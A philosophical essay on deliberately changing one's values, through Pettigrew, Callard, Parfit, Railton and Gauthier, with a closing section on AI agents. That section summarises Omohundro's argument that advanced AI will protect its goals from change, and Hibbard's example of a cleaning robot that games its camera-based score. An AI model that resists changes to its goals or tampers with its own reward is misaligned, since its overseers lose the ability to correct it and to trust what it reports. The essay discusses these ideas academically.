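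The donor might also avoid a leap by changing gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can transform someone although no single step does so. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but decades later the couple realize they could never have imagined such closeness. Similarly, someone who has grieved for one friend may be able to imagine grieving for two. If the donor could extend her concern a little at a time, she might always have a fair idea of the next step. But she still couldn't imagine at the start how she would end up, and, like Gandhi with his series of pills, she would judge each step by values the earlier steps had altered.

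### Weighing past, present and future selves

Even if the donor knew exactly what she would value after taking the pill, she would still have to decide whose values should count. Pettigrew came to this problem after struggling for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values.

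To evaluate an option, he asks how much each of his past, present and future selves would value the outcome. He multiplies each utility by a weight for how much that self counts, with the weights summing to 1, and adds the results. If he isn't sure what will happen, he does this for every possible outcome and averages the totals by probability. He sets the probabilities using only his present beliefs, since these already take account of whatever evidence he has. He thinks values are different. If someone decides for a group using her own best estimate of the facts, the other members can't complain, but they can if she considers only her own wishes.

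Pettigrew applies the rule to Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She likes some independence, so her past and present selves value a police career at 2. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, and she expects that after some years in the police she will value that career at 18. All her selves would value a conservation career at 6. If w is the weight given to her future self, the police career scores 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w, and it beats conservation when w is more than a quarter.

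| Weight of Aneri's future self | Score of the police career | Score of the conservation career | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | equal |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 | police |

These scores make sense only if all of Aneri's selves use the same scale. If the officer she would become tends to exaggerate, and that officer's 18 is worth 9 on the present Aneri's scale, the officer's weight has to exceed four sevenths before the police career wins. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible, since some philosophers doubt that they are, even between two selves of one person.

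The rule can have the strange result that the donor should take the pill even though she now prefers her life without it. Suppose she values her current life at 10, and would go on doing so if she refused the pill. She values the life she would lead on the pill at only 4, because she expects to give away most of what she owns. After taking it, however, she would care so much about the children she had saved that she would value that life at 1,000. If her future self gets a weight of 1 percent, taking the pill scores 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13.96, compared with 10 for refusing it. With the same numbers, the rule would also favor a pill that made her care that much about collecting stamps.

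Pettigrew offers a partial answer using the example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If Fernando gave his later self a fixed weight in the decision, that self could outweigh his present self by wanting the money badly enough. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, so a later Fernando with more extreme values would count for less.

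On this suggestion, the self who has taken the donor's pill would get very little weight, but her decision depends on exactly how little. At a weight of half a percent, the pill scores 8.98 and she should refuse it, while at 1 percent she should take it. She has no obvious way to determine which weight is correct.

Whenever someone weighs the values of their past, present and future selves, the present self has to set the weights. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on these weights, and he admits that the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements. He suggests some considerations, such as whether a person shares memories with another self or benefits from sacrifices that an earlier self made, but the present self still has to decide how much each one matters. If Aneri gives her future self a weight of 0.1 because she doesn't want to become more conformist, her present values have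 still determined the choice. The police officer she would become would no doubt set a higher weight.

Still, the proposal shows that a person could change her values without judging the new ones better. Aneri might join the police because her later self deserves some consideration, without thinking it would be better to value conformity more than she does now. Her case is consistent with the prior-judgment claim, which concerns whether an agent judges the *change* right, because she judges that joining the police is the right choice overall. It is also unclear whether she modifies herself, because the change in her values is only a foreseen side effect.

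### Acting on a reason one knows to be incomplete

Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, does want to change his values. He cares about seriousness in everything, from films to conversation, and thinks his friends' joking is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending more time with her will bring his preferences closer to hers.

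It isn't obvious what reason Giang has to seek Gail's company. If he already saw what was good about frivolity, he would not need her to learn it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the process by which people like him come to value something new "aspiration". *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) explains that, on Callard's account, people often act on "proleptic reasons", which rest on an estimate of a value they cannot yet fully appreciate. Someone may try to acquire a taste for haute cuisine, or to become brave, with only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

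Suppose Giang has noticed that Gail can end a quarrel with a joke when an earnest discussion would have prolonged it. Though he is still serious, he can accept this as a reason to learn from her. He also suspects that this reason misses most of what she enjoys about joking, since someone who joked only to settle quarrels wouldn't be much fun. After some months, he finds himself enjoying a silly story that serves no purpose. He now has a better reason to continue than the one he started with, and he may find his original reason rather comical.

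On this account, Giang starts with a reason that is good enough for the first evening with Gail, and his later reasons come from what he learns as he goes. So his new value doesn't have to follow from his old ones, and he doesn't have to adopt it blindly. He also differs from someone who merely has a second-order desire, because he thinks there is something in frivolity that he is failing to see. An envious woman, for example, may want to lose her envy because it makes her miserable, without supposing that she has anything to learn about her sister's success.

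If the prior-judgment claim requires a person to understand a new value fully before she adopts it, aspiration refutes the claim, because no aspirant could meet that condition. But Giang does judge that frivolity probably has something good in it, and that it is worth spending a few evenings to find out. If he simply enjoyed Gail's company without thinking this, his values might change just as much, but he would not be changing them deliberately. Aspiration is therefore compatible with a weaker claim, in which the earlier judgment can be partial and tentative. Such a judgment may justify only the start of the process. We should not expect the later Giang to defend his love of nonsense by appealing to the quarrels.

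This weaker claim is less useful to Sawin, who needs a belief that doesn't just reflect the new feelings. Giang's feelings may have changed before his beliefs did, since his early grasp of frivolity could itself be a faint version of the new feeling, such as a suppressed urge to smile at one of Gail's jokes.

Unlike Giang, the donor fully holds the judgment but has never felt the concern it recommends. She can say exactly how much more a thousand deaths matter than one, whereas he can barely say what is good about a joke, so she easily satisfies the prior-judgment claim. By aspiring instead of taking the pill, she could find out whether proportional concern is as good as she now judges it to be. She might read the names on a war memorial slowly, trying to give each one the attention she gave the first. By the thirtieth name she might understand something about large losses that her multiplication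 left out, or she might just be tired. Either way, she can reconsider before going further, which a permanent pill doesn't allow.

### Is the value new, or was it there all along?

Someone might object that Giang doesn't acquire a new value, because he valued playfulness all along and Gail only brought it out. Ammann distinguishes value change from the unfolding of a value that a person already holds in a latent form. Her test is whether the person could, in the relevant sense, have taken a different path. If not, the person held the value from the start.

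Ammann's example is a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or the same horror might lead to the view that only a strong state can keep the peace and that it must therefore have a monopoly on force. If experience decides between these views, the adult's value is new, because the early attitude did not contain it. Ammann also argues that people, whose minds are limited, can't have latent attitudes to everything they will encounter, since they begin life without even the concepts for much of it.

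A defender of fixed values can answer that only shallow values change. If you like chocolate and believe there is some in a yellow box, you will want the box until you learn that it is empty, but you will still like chocolate. Likewise, a man who learns to love poetry may have wanted pleasure all along and just found another source of it. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change in a shallower one, and that such explanations are empty. For example, knowing that the man seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take up jazz next.

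This is a good reply to someone who says "pleasure" whatever happens, but it doesn't make Ammann's own test easy to apply. For example, a woman might love Lisbon because she grew up there, and would have loved any other town she grew up in. By the test, her love of Lisbon is a genuine change, since it could have gone otherwise. But someone could also say that she always had a single fixed disposition, to love her home, and that only the facts about her home varied. Which description is correct depends on what "in the relevant sense" means, and Ammann leaves that to common sense. A reader of her post suggests polling people at different ages to see whether their values change, but polls could show only that people's answers change, not which description is correct.

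The donor already cares about one child for that child's own sake, and multiplying extends the same concern to each of the others, so her wish to multiply may be an unfolding of values she already holds. But Wei Dai showed that one can start from similar feelings and divide. If she could have gone either way, her commitment to multiplying is a genuine change by Ammann's test. If her certainty about the drowning child would have brought her back to multiplying whichever argument she met first, the commitment unfolded from something she already held. In that case her present values can justify it, and the difficulty about new values doesn't arise for her belief. It may still arise for her feelings, since no amount of reflection seems to make them follow.

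### Could a wiser version of her decide?

If the donor's present values don't settle the choice, she might ask what she would value if she knew more and reasoned better. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky's account, on which "should" depends on the arguments that would sway her, is similar. Such a view might explain how she can have a reason to adopt a value she neither holds nor understands, because her idealized self already understands it.

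She has many possible idealized selves, and they might not agree. One might spend ten years working in famine relief before reading any philosophy. Another might read philosophy for ten years and think through a case like the famine before encountering it. They could end with the same information and still disagree about how much the thousand matter. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel raised a similar problem about experiencing different lives. If someone lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover all the memories together at the end, and it isn't clear that any human mind could then compare the lives.

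The pill makes the problem worse. A fully informed donor should presumably know what proportional concern is like, and she may have to take the pill to find out. But she should also know what it is like to be indifferent to strangers, and there could be a pill for that too. Whether she endorses multiplying will probably depend on which pill she took last.

A person could use her present standards to choose a procedure for idealizing her values. But then she would be relying on the values she hoped to check, and if those standards conflict, she would have no way to settle the conflict. She could ask instead which procedure her idealized self would approve of, but she can't identify that self until she has chosen a procedure. Requiring the idealized self to approve of how it came about doesn't help much, because brainwashed people often approve of their brainwashing.

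Perhaps every reasonable procedure would lead to the same values. That would be impressive, and even limited agreement is useful. If no remotely plausible version of the donor would value children by the number of letters in their names, she can safely ignore the idea. But suppose all the plausible versions of her agreed on something that horrifies her, such as letting the child in the hospital die to test a theory. That would show that she would come to want this under certain conditions, but she couldn't tell from this alone whether to treat it as a reason to want it now or as a warning about those conditions.

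Sawin need not be troubled by any of this. If there are truths about what people ought to do that don't depend on anyone's reactions, an idealized self's verdict is only evidence about them, and the verdicts of different idealized selves can conflict. It is a problem for those who think the idealized self's verdict is what makes something valuable, since they need one verdict and a reason to accept it.

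Ruth Chang has argued that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to pursue it. The donor has already decided, from her certainty about the pond, that each child in danger matters equally. She hasn't decided whether to care about the thousand enough to part with 2,000 coats. If neither her present values nor her possible wiser selves settle this, she could commit herself to being someone who cares that much, and take the pill. Before committing, she would judge only that such a life was worth choosing, not that it was better than a life with less concern and more coats.

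## Can a calculation recommend feelings that do not follow it?

The donor has assumed that if multiplying is the right way to choose, she would be better off with feelings that follow the multiplication. But taking the pill is also a choice, so she can apply the calculation to it by comparing how much good she would do with the pill and without it.

Suppose she now gives $5,000 a year to projects like the vaccination campaign and will continue for thirty years, for a total of $150,000. On the pill she would give $20,000 a year, but she might find so much concern unbearable. If she has an 80 percent chance of breaking down after one year and never giving again, and a 20 percent chance of lasting all thirty, her expected total is 0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $600,000 = $136,000. If every dollar does the same amount of good, she should refuse the pill. With a 25 percent chance of lasting, her expected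 total would be $165,000 and she should take it.

So someone can accept multiplying as a way of judging acts and still not know which feelings to want, because that also depends on what the feelings would do to her. Parfit makes this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever would make the outcome best. A consequentialist who is unsure of an act's effects multiplies, much as the donor does. Parfit notes that she should judge motives by their effects too, and that the motive of always doing the most good may not have the best effects.

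He gives two main reasons. First, much of people's happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do their work well, and someone who always aimed at the general good would seldom act on these. Second, people deceive themselves. A man who wants somebody dead can easily persuade himself that the death would be for the best, so it is safer if he has a horror of killing that does not give way to every new calculation.

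### A drug for a robbery

Parfit named one of his examples after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In it, a man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He tells the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one.

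If the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious. But the owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He swallows some and is soon reeling around the room, saying that he loves his children and so wants the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he no longer seems likely to remember a license plate, so the robber's best option is to flee.

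The owner was rational to take the drug, even though he might do something dangerous before it wears off, but what he says under its influence is still crazy. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", and he uses it to reject the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. The owner would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but it is still irrational for him to beg someone to shoot his children.

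Less dramatic cases can last for years. Kate, a novelist in another of Parfit's examples, cares more about the quality of her books than about anything else. She sometimes works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. She believes it is irrational to do what makes her less happy, so she thinks she is being irrational when she overworks. But if she cared less about her books, writing would bore her, and she would be even less happy. She therefore has good reason to keep a desire she knows will sometimes make her act against her own interests.

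### Clare and her child

Parfit's Clare is a consequentialist who loves her child. She can either give him some benefit or give a stranger a much larger one, and she chooses her child. She has acted wrongly by her own theory. She could have helped the stranger if she had wanted to, but she loved her child more than she wanted to avoid doing wrong.

Clare's love could still be worth having, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose it adds 1,000 units of well-being to the two lives over the years, but on ten occasions it leads her to do less good than she could have done, by 40 units each time. Subtracting 400 for the ten wrong acts leaves a gain of 600. Clare would do better still if her love switched off on those ten occasions, but Parfit points out that human beings can't adjust their love so finely. If she tried to lose it when a stranger needed her, she would succeed only long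 after the stranger had stopped needing help.

Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing". It would be wrong for her to rid herself of the love, so when she acts on it, she need not feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

Parfit uses an example to answer the objection that this is a roundabout way of saying that she did nothing wrong. A man's enemy will kill his children unless he performs an obscene act on film. The enemy plans to use the film later to threaten the man's career unless he helps with some minor crimes. The man knows he will give in, because he cares too much about his career. He ought to let the enemy make the film, even though this will make him someone who will help with the crimes. But most people would agree that he acts wrongly when he later helps with the crimes to protect his career. So an act can be wrong even if it comes from a disposition that the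 person was right to acquire.

The example counts against the principle, but it doesn't remove all the discomfort about Clare. The blackmailed man would presumably feel some remorse, and we would think he should. But when Clare calls her act wrong, she seems to mean only that another act would have had a better outcome. Parfit answers that in most other cases she would feel remorse for making the outcome worse, so her use of "wrong" keeps its ordinary connection with blame. Someone who thinks that acting wrongly always gives a person a reason for remorse will not accept this answer.

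The donor can't excuse her insensitivity to crowds just by comparing herself with Clare. Clare's love sometimes misleads her, but it does a great deal of good the rest of the time, so the donor would need to show that her weak response to the thousand children also does some good. It may, if Cameron and Payne are right that people suppress their feelings about large groups because they expect to be overwhelmed. If her response is only a limit on what she can imagine, it may do no good, and the case for keeping it depends on whether changing it would do more harm than leaving it alone.

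### Can a true theory be a bad one to believe?

Clare keeps both her consequentialism and her love. Suppose nobody could do this for long, because thinking that love leads to wrong acts gradually damages the love. By consequentialism's own standard, people might then do best to stop believing it. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, everyone ought to come to believe some other theory.

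The harm that comes from believing a theory doesn't refute it, because a belief can be both harmful and true. A patient who knows her real chances may recover more slowly, but her belief about them is still true. To separate whether a moral theory is correct from whether believing it does harm, Parfit imagines that Satan finds out which theory is correct and arranges for belief in it to have terrible effects by the theory's own standard. If the correct theory forbids deceiving people, those who believe it end up deceiving more people, but the theory is still correct.

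In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) similarly imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people reason as followers of Kant. Consequentialists would have reason to convert, and perhaps to erase their theory from human memory. Railton says that this would not affect whether consequentialism is true.

Both examples assume that a moral theory can be true whether or not anyone believes it. Sawin holds this view, but some philosophers think morality is closer to a set of terms people could openly agree to live by. Rawls, for example, requires that everyone be able to accept the principles and acknowledge them publicly. No self-effacing theory could meet this requirement. Railton objects that the requirement begs the question, since it exempts one kind of act, spreading a moral theory, from being judged by its consequences. Parfit leaves the matter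 open because he thinks it depends on what morality is. He also doubts that consequentialism is self-effacing.

One of Parfit's reasons is practical. People who wanted to believe another theory for its good effects would probably have to use something like hypnosis and then forget doing so. If circumstances changed so that the new beliefs made nuclear war more likely, which could happen, nobody would remember having adopted them for their effects. Parfit suggests that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep the evidence of what happened, in case the others ever need to know. Bernard Williams compared this arrangement to colonial government, with an enlightened few managing everyone else's beliefs.

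The donor doesn't need to go that far. She can still believe that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one and refuse the pill for reasons she can remember and discuss.

### Juan, Linda and the well

Someone who keeps her affections because they do good may seem detached from them. Railton describes a devoted husband, John, who is asked why he takes such good care of his wife, Anne. John says that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt, because although John is fond of her, he seems to consult a principle before he attends to her. Railton calls this alienation, which here means a separation between a person's affections and his reasoning.

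He contrasts John with Juan, who says that he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out. He doesn't think about this justification when he buys Linda a present. It still affects how he lives, because he would try to live differently if he came to think that his marriage was morally indefensible.

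Railton calls someone like this a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person is committed to living the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Similarly, a tennis player whose coach tells him that he plays badly because he is obsessed with winning may learn to care about the game itself. He then plays better and enjoys it more, and he never has to hide from himself that he made this change in order to win.

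In Railton's example, Juan and Linda work in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, and he decides to make an extra trip. The fare could instead pay for the charity Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt, and that Juan knows it. Juan goes to see her anyway. According to Railton, this is the wrong act. But if Juan were the kind of person who would have stayed home and written the check, he would be less devoted to Linda. He might also be more cynical and self-centered, and so do less good over his life.

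Railton also considers a view from the philosopher Robert Adams, that an act is a duty if the most useful conscience we could have would demand it. On this view, if that conscience would tell Juan to visit Linda, he does nothing wrong by going, even though the well would have been better for the village. Railton rejects the view because even the most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse effects than another, and he doesn't want to lose sight of the difference.

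Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the conditions under which people would give up a relationship help distinguish one kind of relationship from another. A colleague who has lunch with you every day may enjoy your company for its own sake, but if he would stop the moment you changed jobs, he isn't quite a friend. Cocking and Oakley therefore argue that Railton misidentifies the source of alienation when he tries to cure it by removing the general good from Juan's motives while keeping it as a background condition on the marriage.

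Railton pointed out that nearly every commitment has conditions. A woman can love her husband and her child for their own sakes even though she could put only one of them first in an emergency. This is right, but it may not be enough for Linda. If Juan would leave because she had become cruel, his reason would at least concern her, whereas leaving because his talents had become more useful on another continent would have nothing to do with her. How much this should worry her depends on how likely he is to leave for that kind of reason, and Railton thinks that people with Juan's character don't constantly reconsider their attachments.

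*The Alienation Objection*, an essay on utilitarian ethics, describes another reply, called subsumption, in which direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motivation, so she doesn't need a separate motive for it. The donor's pill might work this way, making her care about each of the thousand children for that child's own sake, with a large total because there were so many of them. Her concern would not depend, as John's concern for Anne does, on a principle about who is well placed to help. But unless the pill left room for partiality, she would still care no more about her own children than about strangers' children, and her own might mind.

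### Getting what you want by wanting something else

Clare's and Juan's affections do good mainly through what they lead people to do and enjoy. A motive can also be useful because other people can see it. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert and that the only other driver will take him home for a large reward, to be paid on arrival. He is a hopeless liar, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay once he was home, because paying would then be worse for him. The driver can tell, and leaves him there. If he had been someone who kept his promises even when doing so was worse for him, the driver would have taken him home.

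The prisoner's dilemma is a standard way to study situations like this. Suppose two record collectors, Ines and Tom, agree to swap records by post. Each can send the promised record or an empty box. Each values the other's record at 5 and their own at 2, so Ines gains 3 if both send their records, gains 5 if only Tom does, loses 2 if only she does, and gains nothing if neither does. Tom's gains are the same with the names reversed.

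| | Tom sends his record | Tom sends an empty box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines sends her record | 3 | −2 |
| Ines sends an empty box | 5 | 0 |

Whatever Tom does, Ines gains 2 by sending an empty box instead of a full one. Tom can reason the same way, so if both care only about records, they end up with 0 each, although an honest swap would have given them 3 each.

Now suppose Tom can read people's motives and sends his record only to those who will send him theirs. With her current values, Ines gets 0. But suppose she comes to care about keeping faith with people who keep faith with her, and that this is worth 4 to her. An honest swap is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 to her and cheating is worth 5, so she will send her record. Tom sees this and sends his. By her old values, which counted only records, she gets 3 instead of 0. Her new concern doesn't make her easy to exploit, because it gives her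 no reason to send a record to someone she can see is about to cheat.

Tom doesn't have to be infallible for Ines to gain by changing her motives. Suppose he judges her correctly with probability p, and she posts her box without knowing what he has concluded. If she has kept her old motives, she fools him with probability 1 − p and expects 5(1 − p) records. If she has changed, she gets 3 when he is right and loses 2 when he wrongly takes her for a cheat, so she expects 3p − 2(1 − p). She does better by changing when p is greater than 0.7. At 0.9 she expects 2.5 with the new motives and 0.5 with the old. At 0.6 she expects 1 with the new motives and 2 with the old.

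The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement*. In MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to become disposed to act morally toward people with the same disposition, because this brings the most utility one can get from dealing with them, and that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer.

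Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The example of Ines has the same limitation because it takes Tom's policy as given. If Tom were also deciding what sort of person to become, each would gain from changing only if the other changed too, so if neither had changed, neither would have a reason to go first.

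Gauthier also has to show that sending the record is rational when the moment comes, and Parfit denies that this follows. In his example, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, which is a good gamble, since the master has no reason to threaten a person who won't listen. One day the master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. It was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition, but Parfit thinks it was plainly irrational to act on it when refusing meant death.

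In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, MacIntosh (1993) proposes a different route to cooperation, in which a person changes her preferences. He agrees that a rational person always does what best satisfies her preferences. Ines therefore doesn't need a special theory of rationality to justify sending her record, because she now prefers an honest swap to a successful cheat.

It is less clear how she would acquire the preference. The toxin puzzle suggests that people can't come to want something just because wanting it would benefit them. MacIntosh thinks that a rational person's preferences would change automatically once she saw the advantage, but he doesn't rely on this. She could instead take a pill, see a hypnotist or spend time with different people.

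MacIntosh gives two examples with marbles. Suppose I have a large bag of marbles and you want as many of them as possible. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you will come to want exactly five. If you agree, you get five marbles instead of none and are content with them. In the harder version, I will give you five only if you come to hate marbles, and I will then force them on you. MacIntosh thinks you should still accept, because you are choosing by your present preferences, and they favor a future in which you have five marbles over one in which you have none.

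One objection is that you can't satisfy a desire by getting rid of it, since by the time the marbles arrive you no longer want them. MacIntosh replies that people rationally want many things to happen after they are dead. A mother buys life insurance so that her children will have money after her death. She will get no satisfaction from it then, but the purchase makes sense because she wants her children to be provided for.

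This defense works better for some desires than for others. Most people who want marbles want to enjoy playing with them, and MacIntosh accepts that someone who has lost a desire of that kind can't satisfy it. The donor's desire is more like the mother's, because the donor wants children to live whether or not she is pleased about it. Suppose she were a surgeon whose pity for sick children made her hands shake. If a drug could end the pity and steady her hands, her pity would give her a reason to take it.

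### Feelings as promises

People can read some of one another's feelings, at least roughly. Frank (1987) begins *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* with blushing, which can reveal a lie and embarrass the liar. But where people need to trust one another, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Frank models people's tastes as depending on how well they help solve such problems of trust. The resulting tastes are very different from those of the self-interested person in ordinary economic models.

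Schelling had described one of these problems, in which a kidnapper wants to let his victim go but is afraid that she will identify him. She promises not to, but once she is free she will lose nothing by breaking her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could betray the other. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out, few kidnap victims have anything bad enough to confess. In ordinary life people rely on emotions instead. Someone who would feel wretched about cheating a friend has a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching, and the friend can often tell that they would feel this way.

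Prospect also describes a similar idea from the biologist Robert Trivers, who thought emotions stand between an inner calculator and outward behavior. A bird whose mate is injured may do best to desert him for a healthy male. A person with normal feelings stays with her injured mate, and this may benefit her in the long run because it holds marriages together through bad times.

A feeling can work as a promise only if it is hard to fake and hard to get rid of, which limits what people can gain by deliberately changing their feelings. If Ines could take a pill for loyalty before each swap and an antidote before she went to the post office, Tom would learn nothing useful from seeing what she felt at the swap. The more easily people could redesign their emotions, the less others could infer from signs of emotion such as blushing.

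It also gives the donor a reason to hesitate, one she may not have considered. Her friends trust her partly because they can see she cares about them in particular. If they knew she had taken a pill that made her concern depend on the number of people affected, they might wonder whether she would still help them if she had to choose between them and two strangers.

### Approving of the change but not of the new values

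The owner who takes the drug against the robber is a difficult case for the view that people change their values only toward values they approve of. He thinks it is right to take the drug, but he would be horrified by the wishes it will give him. Similarly, the marble lover who agrees to hate marbles thinks that the bargain is good and that marbles are wonderful.

Neither case refutes the prior-judgment claim, which requires only that the agent judge the change right. But the cases show that we may learn little from that judgment. Ordinarily, if a man works hard to become more patient, we infer that he thinks patience is good. We can't safely infer this if he might be doing it because his employer promotes patient people, or because a robber is in the house.

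The cases do give Sawin some help in separating moral beliefs from future feelings. The surgeon makes herself feel less for sick children because she believes they matter enormously. Her belief can hardly reflect her future indifference, but it could still reflect the pity she feels now, so the cases leave open whether her motive is a belief or a present desire.

A person can also agree with Sawin about multiplying without expecting to change her feelings to match it. She may calculate that modifying herself would be wrong, as the donor did when she had only a 20 percent chance of bearing the pill.

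### What happens when the advantage is gone?

Suppose Tom dies, and Ines arranges to swap records with a stranger who can't read anybody's motives. His arrives before she has posted hers. Before she changed her values, Ines would have kept both records, but now she sends hers, which leaves her worse off by 2 on the old measure.

She acquired her concern for keeping faith because it benefited her, and in this case it no longer does. But she no longer judges the concern by that standard. If someone offered to restore her old motives, she would see that they would lead her to cheat people who had been honest with her, and she now minds that. MacIntosh accepts this consequence. A person who has changed her preferences may later have reason to change them again, but only if doing so would serve her new preferences. The marble hater, for instance, should learn to love marbles again if he meets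 somebody who will take them away on that condition.

Some useful changes leave a person better protected than the slave on the island was when his master asked for the coconut. The drug in the robbery wears off, and the owner's old values come back without his having to choose them. The tennis player never lost his wish to win, and he would have given up his new attitude if his game had got worse. Juan likewise keeps a background commitment to doing good, which can lead him to reconsider. So before an agent makes a change, it matters whether it will still have its old aim afterwards and be able to notice when the reason for the change has gone.

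Ines might try to have both by arranging for her loyalty to expire. It would have to last until she had posted her record, because otherwise Tom would foresee that she was going to cheat. If she wants to keep swapping with people like Tom all her life, her loyalty can never safely expire.

A person can also find new reasons for an attitude that she adopted for its advantages. After some years, Ines may enjoy being someone others can rely on, and be glad that strangers don't get empty boxes. Then she no longer needs the original reason. If she finds no such reasons and remembers only that loyalty once benefited her, she may not stay loyal for long when she handles expensive parcels.

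### Dividing the money instead of changing the heart

All of these changes are risky, and the donor has a simpler option. She can leave her feelings alone and use multiplication to decide only some of what she does. For example, she could give part of her money each year to whatever comes out best in the calculation and the rest to whatever moves her.

Within a single year, splitting the money is a mistake by her own standard. Suppose her yearly budget would score 10 if it all went to campaigns like the vaccination one and 0.9 if it all went to operations like the one on the single child, and that half the money does half the good. An even split would score 5.45. Splitting makes sense only if it affects something else, such as how long she keeps giving. The years in the table below are invented to show how this could work.

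| Share for the campaigns | Score each year | Years before she stops giving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 8 | 72.7 |
| 50% | 5.45 | 12 | 65.4 |
| 0% | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |

With these figures, she should give a tenth of the money to the causes that move her. Doing so lowers the yearly score by less than a tenth and keeps her giving for three more years. If she would give for just as long without supporting those causes, she should give everything to the campaigns.

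There is some reason to think the effect is real. Wei Dai's utilitarian began to procrastinate after he gave up the charities he felt warmly about, though he is only one person and his procrastination may have had other causes. Experiments by Moche and colleagues, in which deliberation mainly reduced gifts to a single child, point to a different risk. A donor who decides all her gifts by calculation might cut the ones she feels warmly about without increasing the others. She can prevent this by setting the amounts in advance, so that whatever she takes from one kind of gift goes to the other.

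The arrangement also gives her an excuse. She can tell herself that she will lose heart unless she gives a little more to the causes she loves, and she is badly placed to judge whether this is true. Kate could make the same excuse for her overwork, and Juan for his train fares. But the donor can test it by giving a tenth to the causes that move her for a few years, then a twentieth, and recording whether her total giving falls. If it does, she can go back to a tenth, whereas she couldn't undo the effects of a permanent pill.

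## When would an artificial agent rewrite its own goals?

The donor can change her feelings only indirectly, and she has to guess what a pill or years of practice would do to her. A program that can edit its own code could change its goal more directly. If one line of the code defines what counts as success, the program could replace it. But many researchers expect a capable agent to leave that line unchanged.

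Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the reasoning with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Fewer would result if it switched, so it keeps its old goal. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he doesn't now want people to be murdered.

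Researchers use the term "goal preservation" for an agent's tendency to keep its current goals. Omohundro classes this tendency as a "drive", meaning it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He also described three exceptions, which Miller and colleagues summarize. An agent may change its goals if it has a preference about the form of its own utility function, if storing that function takes so many resources that it would do better with a shorter one, or if it gains by showing others that its goals have changed. For instance, it might add a desire for revenge and let others know, to deter attacks.

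### Hibbard's proof

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gave a version of the argument as a mathematical proof. Hibbard was worried about agents that deceive themselves. For example, a cleaning robot that scores itself by what its camera shows could get full marks by taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens. He proposed defining the utility function in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that covering the lens would only make the robot less certain about the floor. But the robot might still rewrite its utility function so that pictures counted, and he asked whether it would.

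In Hibbard's framework, the agent follows a policy, a procedure for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent also picks the policy it will follow next. Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that the agent will always keep its current policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

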